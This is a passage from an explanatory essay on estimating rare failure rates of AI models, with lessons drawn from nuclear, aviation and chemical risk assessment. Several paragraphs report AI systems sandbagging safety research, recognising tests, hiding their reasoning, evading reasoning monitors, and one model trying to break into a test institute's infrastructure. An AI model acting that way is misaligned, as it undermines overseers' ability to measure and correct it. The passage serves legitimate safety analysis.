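A developer also needs to know about prompts that nobody has written yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, tried to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

For each test prompt, they measured the probability of a bad answer, even if the model never gave one during the test. They found that the worst probability rises in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts, n, grows. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst prompt in n, then

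log(1/Q(n)) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the developer estimates from the ten worst test prompts. With invented numbers in which the logarithm halves each time n grows tenfold, this looks as follows:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad answer to the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 3 |

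A developer that stopped after 1,000 prompts might never have seen a bad answer, and could still learn that trouble was coming.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of failure rates on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure rate among up to 90,000. To save money, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72 percent of the time.

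The experiment's weakness is that its test prompts and deployment prompts came from the same source. Real attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

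Their two reasons are that the worst probabilities may climb faster than the formula allows and that the deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. No analysis of the tested prompts can reveal what a model does with a kind of prompt that isn't among them.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest changing the model so that forecasts from small tests are accurate. In two artificial settings, training models this way cut the forecasts' average squared error by factors of 14 to 60. An aircraft engineer does something similar when she chooses a structure she can analyse over a slightly lighter one she can't. It is too early to know whether this works for a frontier model.

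### Predicting a release

The most practical evidence that failure rates can be estimated comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real traffic and compared the results.

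The simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, got the direction right in 54 percent of the cases they covered, compared with 92 percent for the simulation on the same cases.

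The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute this mostly to differences between the simulation and the real product. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, largely because little had changed.

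This is still an achievement, because anyone with access to the traffic can check a published forecast against what happened. But the method doesn't capture the rarest failures, since a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss one that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, another use of importance sampling.

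Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and servers, and a developer can't safely test it on the real ones, because it might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, guided by the original code and records of past responses. When a judge model was given a real and a simulated transcript, it did no better than chance at picking out the real one. This suggests that the simulated responses are realistic, but the judge was also an AI model and might overlook the same details as the simulator.

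### Why tests are not samples of use

The rule of three works only if the tests are random draws from the situations the system will face. Tests of AI models usually aren't, and models can often distinguish them from real use. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, and 5.38 percent of real conversations. The tests were often recognizable by their format, for example when a prompt read like an exam question.

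Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test but fails once in 1,000 real uses. If it passed 10,000 tests that it recognised, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 3 in 10,000. At a billion real uses a day, it would fail about a million times a day. More tests of the same kind would push the estimated bound further below the true rate.

OpenAI's simulated conversations look much more like real ones, so models are less likely to recognize them as tests. But developers still use conventional tests for the most serious dangers, and models seem to be recognizing tests more often. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor did. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, concluded that this made its own results less useful.

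Models can also perform below their ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety research. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the task was framed as safety work and about 16 percent when the same kind of task was framed as improving AI capabilities. A developer that tested only one framing would misjudge what the model can do.

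Cheating distorts results in the other direction. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to catch models cheating in its capability tests, and treats the number of attempts it detects as a lower bound on the true number. In one cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

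Researchers often detect deception by reading a model's written reasoning. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI found that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors, although mostly in tests where they were told to try. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies, the estimated rate of deception will be half the true rate, and the statistics will not reveal the error.

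The failure rate on ordinary traffic is a very poor measure of the danger from attackers, because they choose their prompts and can keep trying. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, someone who asks 30,000 times has a 95 percent chance of getting that answer at least once. An attacker who finds a better wording will need far fewer attempts.

Finally, the system keeps changing. Williams and colleagues studied four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within a release than between releases, partly because OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions during a release. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds of another year without failure assume that the system and its job stay the same.

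### Adding up an attack

Researchers build risk models for harms such as power grid attacks because developers cannot run repeated real attacks to measure how often they succeed. Each model divides the route to harm into steps, which researchers estimate separately. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, introduced one of the two leading methods, and the nine cyberattack models described earlier use it.

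*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The modeller picks a representative attacker, target and method, and divides the attack into steps using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. The modeller then takes estimates of each factor, with and without AI, from historical records and experts, and turns them into probability distributions. A computer draws one value from each distribution, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of annual damage.

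In the invented power grid example, multiplying the four factors gave a central estimate of $120 million a year. Suppose the experts are 90 percent sure of each factor to within a factor of 3 either way, which would be impressively good. The spread of the total depends on whether the errors are related:

| Assumption about the errors | 90 percent range for annual damage |
|---|---|
| Unrelated, so they partly cancel out | $13 million to $1.1 billion |
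| All in the same direction | $1.5 million to $9.7 billion |

The uncertainties combine to a factor of 9 either way in the first row and a factor of 81 in the second. If the regulator's limit were $500 million a year, the central estimate would fall well below it, but the top of both ranges would exceed it. The regulator would have to decide which part of the range to compare with the limit, and that choice could matter more than the limit itself.

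Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat the factors as unrelated, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from defenders. Modelling these connections properly soon becomes laborious, since five factors have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten have 45.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects that can represent such connections. A single box for the model's general hacking skill could feed into both the malware step and the hiding step, and the modeller can update the whole diagram when new evidence arrives. But the modeller has to estimate a probability for every combination of causes, so a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't represent loops, such as attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

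Wisakanto and colleagues estimate risk in bands rather than exact figures. As Jackson and colleagues summarise the method, an assessor examines a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces how each could lead to harm, places the risk in a band, and records the assumptions. Bands better reflect how little anyone knows, but a regulator can't enforce a limit that falls in the middle of one.

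Jackson and colleagues also gathered 22 experts for a workshop on these methods and found no consensus on which is the state of the art. Participants pointed out that a model covers only the scenarios somebody chose to include, so many current methods give something like a lower bound on the total risk. A regulator needs an upper bound to declare a system safe. The models also can't be checked against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened.

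Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are also scarce and expensive. Replacing them with language models is at least a little circular, because AI models would be estimating how dangerous AI models are. A model that can recognise a test might also recognise how its answers will be used.

### What the forecasters thought

When people can't build even a risk model, they resort to asking experts for a probability. The most careful attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade each other.

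| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Upper quartile | 12% | 1% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Lower quartile | 0.25% | Close to zero |

The median estimates of the AI experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of eight. The gap between a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster is at least a factor of 100. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for being persuasive.

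The institute later checked forecasts for some of the tournament's short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given about a 2 percent chance, and AI experts about 9 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July of that year. This suggests that a good record in forecasting geopolitics doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI. It doesn't show that the extinction estimates were too low, because they depend on more than the speed of AI progress.

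### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these extinction estimates. They give their reasons in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. One is to point to similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Another is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because they have recorded thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan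 and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A forecaster might reply that people should trust her judgement because of her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment. Imagine two forecasters who somehow know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, and so reports 1 percent for a one-in-a-million event. The second forecaster exaggerates some tiny risks ten-thousandfold, but her mistakes affect only 1 event in 100 and barely change her average score. If her floor is ε, the number of forecasts needed to show that she is worse is roughly

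N ≈ 1/ε⁴

under a common scoring rule that uses logarithms. For a floor of 1 percent, that is a hundred million forecasts. Under the other common rule, the Brier score, it is about a trillion. Track records therefore can't reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They punish the opposite mistake severely, since a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. An unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

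This argument is convincing about the numbers, but less so as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that governments reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 1 percent or one in a million, nobody can tell that it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that development should be allowed because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. A nuclear regulator puts it on the operator, and would refuse permission given the same ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, but that claim looks weaker after the Olympiad result.

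The modellers accept much of the criticism. Jackson and colleagues concede that nobody can show a risk model to be valid without checking it against outcomes. They reply that waiting for catastrophes would defeat the purpose, and that decision-makers need help with uncertain choices more than they need perfect predictions. People who build a model have to write down their assumptions and can see which ones matter. For example, if doubling the assumed number of attackers hardly changes the result, people don't need to argue about that number.

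Two risk models can also give very different estimates of total damage and still support the same policy. If one predicts $50 million a year and the other $5 billion, but in both, faster software updates would prevent more damage than screening users, a government can act on that. This is a good argument for using risk models to choose between safeguards, but it doesn't support a rule that a system may be released if its risk is below one in a million, because such a rule depends on the figure on which the models differ.

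### Sorting the harms

The table below runs from the harms that people can estimate best to those they can hardly estimate at all.

| Harm | What an estimate rests on | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Common misbehaviour in chat | Simulated conversations, checked after release | Usually within a factor of 5, occasionally off by 20 |
| Rare harmful answers to a known question | Importance sampling, with access to the model's weights | Often within a factor of about 16, but only in small models |
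| The worst answer across a whole deployment | Extrapolation from the worst test prompts | Often within a factor of 10 if use stays the same, and otherwise often too low |
| Cyberattacks with AI help | Attack records, hacking tests and expert judgement | Perhaps the right order of magnitude, with some scenarios missing |
| Biological attacks with AI help | Laboratory tests and expert judgement, with very few past cases | Good enough to compare safeguards, probably not to enforce a limit |
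| Sabotage by a model that recognises tests | Tests that the model may see through | Little better than a lower bound |
| Human extinction | Opinion | No agreement within a factor of 100 |

Failure rates are harder to estimate for the worse harms towards the bottom of the table, because society tolerates fewer cases of them. Everyday misbehaviour is tolerated often enough for developers to measure it, so a regulator could set a limit for the top row today, require a forecast before each release, and compare the forecast with the real rate a month later. A limit of one in a million for sabotage or extinction would express what society wants, but no one could test whether a developer had met it.

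As more cyberattacks happen, the total damage should become easier to estimate, which might move them up the table. But the share that a particular model is responsible for should become harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that estimating AI's contribution requires knowing how many attacks would have succeeded without it. As ordinary hackers come to use AI for everything, there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare with.

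## How numerical targets have performed

Older industries have had decades to compare the risks they calculated with the accidents that followed. Their estimates of total risk have often been too low, sometimes by a factor of a thousand. Airliners are the main exception, although their numerical limits are only part of the reason.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first attempt to calculate the whole risk of a nuclear power plant. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study for the US government. His team drew event trees and fault trees for two American plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, which means a country with a hundred such reactors could expect about one meltdown every 200 years.

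The NRC then asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but much of the execution poor. They couldn't say whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. Rasmussen's team had made reactors look safer than they were by not dealing adequately with common cause failures, and more dangerous by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident.

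The NRC responded that it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). Some analysts thought the figures were too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the average result was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

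On 28 March 1979, six months after the review, a pump fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused a relief valve to open. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

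Rasmussen's team had partly anticipated the accident at Three Mile Island by identifying small leaks, disturbances such as a stopped pump, and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators were giving these risks enough attention. But Rasmussen's team had mostly modelled operators who failed to act, whereas the operators in the accident acted on a false belief. Neither of the two plants the team had studied came from the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor.

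American reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years before the Three Mile Island accident. At one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of having one so early was 1 in 50. At a rate twelve times lower, it would have been about 1 in 600. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* (WASH-1400 is the study's report number) nevertheless concludes that the accident was consistent with the study's estimates. That conclusion concerns the release of radiation, which was very small because the containment building held. It has little bearing on the melted core, and engineers didn't learn how much of the core had melted until years later.

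### Thirteen generators

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju works out how safe that might look on paper. If each generator has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that exactly 12 fail together is

13 × (0.1)¹² × 0.9 ≈ 1 in 100 billion

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of Fukushima's generators at once, and three reactors melted down. The toy reactor's flooded basement was the same kind of problem, and several of Fukushima's generators were in basements. A thirteenth or even a thirtieth generator would have lowered the calculated risk but given very little protection against the tsunami.

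Nobody seriously used such a crude calculation to license the Fukushima plant, but a better one would still have needed a figure for the tsunami. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, while the plant's defences assumed about 6. The company did not act on this before the tsunami came. The failure was therefore partly one of analysis and partly one of management, and a numerical target could have helped only if someone had made sure the calculation used the new estimate.

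NRC staff acknowledge that probabilistic risk assessment is less mature for some external hazards, including tsunamis, than for faults inside the plant (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*).

### Counting meltdowns

Dividing the number of accidents by the years of operation gives an observed frequency to compare with the target. The sum is trivial, but people who do it get very different answers, because they disagree about what to count:

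| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors with the same broad types of containment as Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| All reactors ever connected to a grid, including early experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Commercial reactors, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
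| American commercial reactors | 1 | About 3,800 | 1 in 3,800 |

The first two rows come from estimates that Siu and colleagues collected, and the next two from Raju. His list includes accidents that few people remember, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969, when 50 kilograms of fuel melted.

If every commercial reactor in the world had exactly met the NRC's core-melt benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected number of meltdowns by the end of 2012 would have been about 1.5. The chance of at least the eight that occurred would have been about 1 in 5,300. That figure treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, but the same tsunami caused all three. Counting them as one accident raises the chance to about 1 in 200, which is still too low to attribute to bad luck.

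The American record looks much better. At the benchmark rate, American reactors had about a one in three chance of at least one meltdown in 3,800 reactor-years, so Three Mile Island doesn't show that they missed the target. But a single accident is also quite consistent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, five times the benchmark, so the record doesn't show that they met the target either.

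Large releases of radiation are further from their target. Raju counts five worldwide in the same 15,247 reactor-years, or about one every 3,000 reactor-years, whereas the stricter American target that Behrens and Özcan list is one every million. He includes Three Mile Island, which is hard to justify given how little radiation escaped. Leaving it out and counting Fukushima once reduces the total to two, or one every 7,600 reactor-years. That is still about 130 times as often as the American target allows, although neither accident happened in America.

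Manufacturers calculate much lower risks for their new designs. Areva put the risk of core damage in its EPR reactor at 1 in 1.4 million per year, and Westinghouse put its AP1000 at 1 in 2 million. Raju argues that the historical record rules out such figures with near certainty, even if safety has improved considerably.

Siu and colleagues object that calculations like his treat all reactors as interchangeable. Within the United States alone, assessed risk differs more than tenfold between plants because of their designs and locations. This is a fair objection to using a French accident from 1969 to judge a reactor designed in the 2000s. There is also evidence that reactors have changed. SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* finds that costly accidents became much less frequent after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but that their rate has been roughly constant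 since.

However, the objection also removes the only direct check on the manufacturers' figures. By the rule of three, confirming a rate below 1 in a million takes 3 million reactor-years without an accident. The world's 440 or so reactors would need almost 7,000 years for that, even if they were all the new design. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers in 1978, had already doubted in a footnote to the review that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt rate well below the limit set by experience.

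### One in 100,000

NASA's managers had an even more optimistic figure for the Space Shuttle. After Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

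Feynman traced the managers' optimism partly to the reasoning in a NASA document that a spacecraft carrying people must have a probability of success very close to 1, which is what NASA needed to be true. A range safety official had instead looked at the record of earlier rockets and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring this down to 1 in 100.

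NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39 percent if the engineers' estimate had been right.

Even the engineers may have underestimated the risk of the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what they had since learned about the vehicle to estimate that each of the first flights had carried a risk of roughly 1 in 10. At that rate, the 24 successful flights before Challenger had about an 8 percent chance of happening. By the rule of three, 24 successes rule out only a risk above about 1 in 8, at 95 percent confidence.

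The shuttle is weaker evidence against probabilistic risk assessment than it first appears, because nobody had used event trees to calculate the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. It is good evidence against accepting a number without seeing how it was derived. A regulator who saw only the managers' estimate would have had no reason to worry. Asking the engineers for their own estimate would have revealed that managers and engineers in the same organisation disagreed by a factor of 1,000.

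### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, European researchers tested whether such disagreements would disappear if competent, disinterested analysts used proper methods. In their project, called ASSURANCE, seven teams assessed the same plant, which stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. It had one refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks holding 100 tonnes each. The teams were experienced, and one came from HSE, the British regulator. They received the same documents, visited the site together and agreed on some common assumptions.

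Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the results:

| Result | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency with which the arm that unloads trucks breaks or comes loose | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years | 14,000 |
| Number of people affected by an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
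| Distance at which gas from a ruptured pressurised tank could kill | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| Average distance within which a resident's risk of death is above 1 in a million per year | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |

The last row is the most encouraging because it combines many possible accidents, so some errors cancel out. But a town that banned housing inside the larger circle would still lose four times as much land as one that used the smaller. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, the distances ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

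Many causes of the differences between estimates were mundane. For one pipe, teams counted lengths from 10 to 900 metres. Some assumed it was in use all year, while another assumed 20 hours a year. These two choices alone could make two estimates differ by a factor of about 40,000. Teams also took failure rates from different databases, or different figures from the same database, and disagreed about which causes of failure to include. Some of the physics was uncertain too, particularly how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank spilled it onto water.

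Readers probably could not have told from the teams' own error bars how much the estimates differed. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise of this kind in which the spread between teams was much wider than the error range any single team gave. Rasmussen's study also understated its uncertainty.

The teams agreed much better on which accidents were more likely. All six that calculated frequencies ranked the sudden rupture of a truck's tank last, and four of the six ranked the failure of the arm that unloads ships among the most likely. The seventh team counted the independent failures each accident would require, without considering how probable each failure was, and reached nearly the opposite ranking. It put the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely. This is a reason to worry about replacing probabilities with a simple count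 of safeguards.

The six teams also agreed on the decision, since all their figures put the plant above the tolerable limit for accidents affecting many people. This was an easy case because the organisers had invented a much denser population around the plant to bring out differences between the teams. For a plant close to the limit, the choice of consultant could have decided whether it passed.

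### One method for everyone

The Netherlands had this problem, because Dutch law bans new houses wherever a chemical plant exposes residents to more than a 1 in a million annual risk of death. The distance from the plant at which the risk falls to that limit can be worth a lot of money. In 2001 a separate Dutch comparison found that consultants using different software got significantly different results. The government responded by prescribing one manual and one program, Safeti-NL, which it selected in 2006 and wrote into law in 2008.

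This made results much more uniform, and officials and companies argued less, according to *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013). Officials could also run the same program as the companies, and sometimes found that the data in a company's report differed from the data the company had entered in the program. The evaluators work for the public institute that maintains the method, but they are frank about its problems. About 190 organisations had licences for the software in 2010 and together carried out only around 250 assessments a year, so many users had very little practice.

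A method can give stable answers that are wrong. In *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013) examined the method's predictions for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), where a heated tank can burst in a fireball. After a long investigation, they traced the failure rate for pressure vessels to three studies published between 1969 and 1975, mostly of steam vessels. Dutch analysts had then cut the rate at least tenfold around the end of the 1970s, without a proper explanation. British regulators use a probability for this kind of explosion that is 40 to 140 times higher than the Dutch figure.

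The choice changes the calculated safety distance. At a typical station where the tanker trucks have no heat-resistant coating, the prescribed method puts the 1 in a million line 50 metres from the filling point. The line moves to 100 metres if the explosion is 50 percent more likely, and to 190 metres if it is ten times more likely. Van Xanten and colleagues call the method's consistency "artificially high" because the government achieved it by fixing the inputs.

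Fixed inputs also remove much of the reason for calculating. An operator who trains its staff better or inspects its tanks more often gets almost no credit, because the manual assigns the same failure rates to everyone. New science is adopted slowly because a better model might move the line across somebody's building plot. Companies asked to use a different model only twice in the first five years. RIVM, the institute responsible, still lists Safeti-NL among its prescribed methods.

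An AI regulator could make the same trade. If it required every developer to assume the same number of attackers and run the same tests, their risk estimates would agree closely and outsiders could compare them, but the agreement would not show whether the assumed number was right.

### Why aviation did better

Airline travel has become much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

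The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours explains only some of this. It applies to an aircraft's own systems, which caused about a tenth of accidents when regulators chose the limit. Better training, better weather forecasts and devices that warn pilots of mountains ahead also helped. Still, aircraft systems have become very reliable, and experience has mostly not contradicted the calculated risks.

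The main reason is that mistakes in aviation show up quickly. Suppose one type of aircraft makes 2 million flights a year and has a fault that causes a crash once in a million flights. On average, the first crash will happen after six months. If all 440 of the world's reactors shared a fault that melted a reactor's core once in 10,000 years of operation, the first meltdown would happen after about 23 years on average, and by then half the reactors might have a different design.

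Aviation engineers have also wrongly assumed that safeguards would fail independently. The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems, and its makers thought losing all three was so unlikely that pilots had no procedure for it. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and fragments cut the lines of all three systems. The crew managed to crash-land at Sioux City, Iowa, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

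Aviation differed in its response to the accident. Independent investigators recovered the flight recorders and much of the engine, and published what they found. Regulators then ordered changes to every DC-10 to correct for the error in one calculation, including a valve that keeps some of the fluid from draining out when a line breaks. Designers of later aircraft knew to keep the lines apart.

### Software without a failure rate

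The billion-hour limit also has a large exception, which is the software that modern airliners depend on. Instead of a failure rate, regulators ask manufacturers to develop it with a degree of care that depends on how much harm an error could do. The industry's standard, DO-178C, defines five levels:

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour for the system | Software level | Objectives the developer must meet |
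|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | No strict limit | D | 26 |
| None | None | E | 0 |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, code reviews, tests and records. Some Level A objectives are especially demanding. For example, if the software lets the engines reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the developer must show by testing that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

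A manufacturer is not allowed to convert these levels into failure rates. When it reports that a flight control system meets the one in a billion limit, the figure covers broken wires and failed sensors but not the software, for which the manufacturer provides only a record of how carefully people wrote it. So aviation, the industry with the best record on numerical targets, doesn't apply them to software, the component that most resembles an AI model. Its alternative is hard to copy for AI. Level A works because engineers can trace every line of code to a requirement, and no developer can do this for the billions of numbers inside a neural network.

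### Four seconds

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a numerical assessment can go wrong even in aviation. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

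Boeing considered this possibility and classed it as "major" in normal flight, rather than "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail. Federal guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a reaction within about four seconds. The rules allow a major failure at most once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate that a single sensor can meet. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the rules would not have allowed any single fault to cause it.

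The assumption about the pilots therefore made a 10,000-fold difference. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. To keep crashes to one in a billion hours, pilots would have to cope with the failure 9,999 times in 10,000. If they cope 99 times in 100, the aircraft crashes 100 times as often as the limit allows.

Boeing's simulations hadn't reproduced all the cockpit effects of a faulty sensor, such as a shaking control column and several warnings at once. According to a later congressional investigation, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. In October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air 737 MAX countered the software more than 20 times before the plane crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people.

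After the first crash, the FAA calculated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once.

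No component broke its reliability limit in these accidents, and the software worked as specified. The error was in Boeing's assumption about how severe the failure would be, which it made before calculating any probabilities. AI developers make a similar assumption whenever they count on a human to catch a model's mistakes. If a risk estimate includes a 99 percent chance that an engineer will notice an agent sabotaging a project, that figure should be based on tests of engineers who were tired, busy and not expecting sabotage.

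### Norway adds uncertainty

In 1981, Norway's offshore regulator set a numerical limit on the accidents that companies could ignore when designing a platform. For each type of accident, the ignored events could have a combined chance of no more than about 1 in 10,000 per year of disabling a main safety function, such as the escape routes.

In 2015 the regulator changed its definition of risk from a combination of probability and consequence to "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty". One motive, according to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *New definition of the risk concept* (2016), was that every year the industry had incidents that could have become major accidents in slightly different circumstances.

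The other motive was distrust of the analyses. According to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Clarification of the risk concept*, companies' assessments rested on assumptions and experience whose soundness was hard to judge. Bjørnar Heide, who led the work, warned that people with too narrow an understanding would be surprised. Aven similarly argues that a probability is only as good as the knowledge it is based on.

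The regulator called the change a clarification and added no new requirements. It also kept a numerical limit of 1 in 10,000 per year in its rules for designing platforms. Companies re-examined their methods in response. Norwegian Oil and Gas' *Enhanced risk assessment and management* (2015) describes a working group that the industry set up to find ways to make risk analyses more useful. But a company can easily satisfy a definition in a guideline by adding a paragraph about uncertainty to its existing calculation, and the regulator has to notice when this happens.

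### Wrong totals, useful repairs

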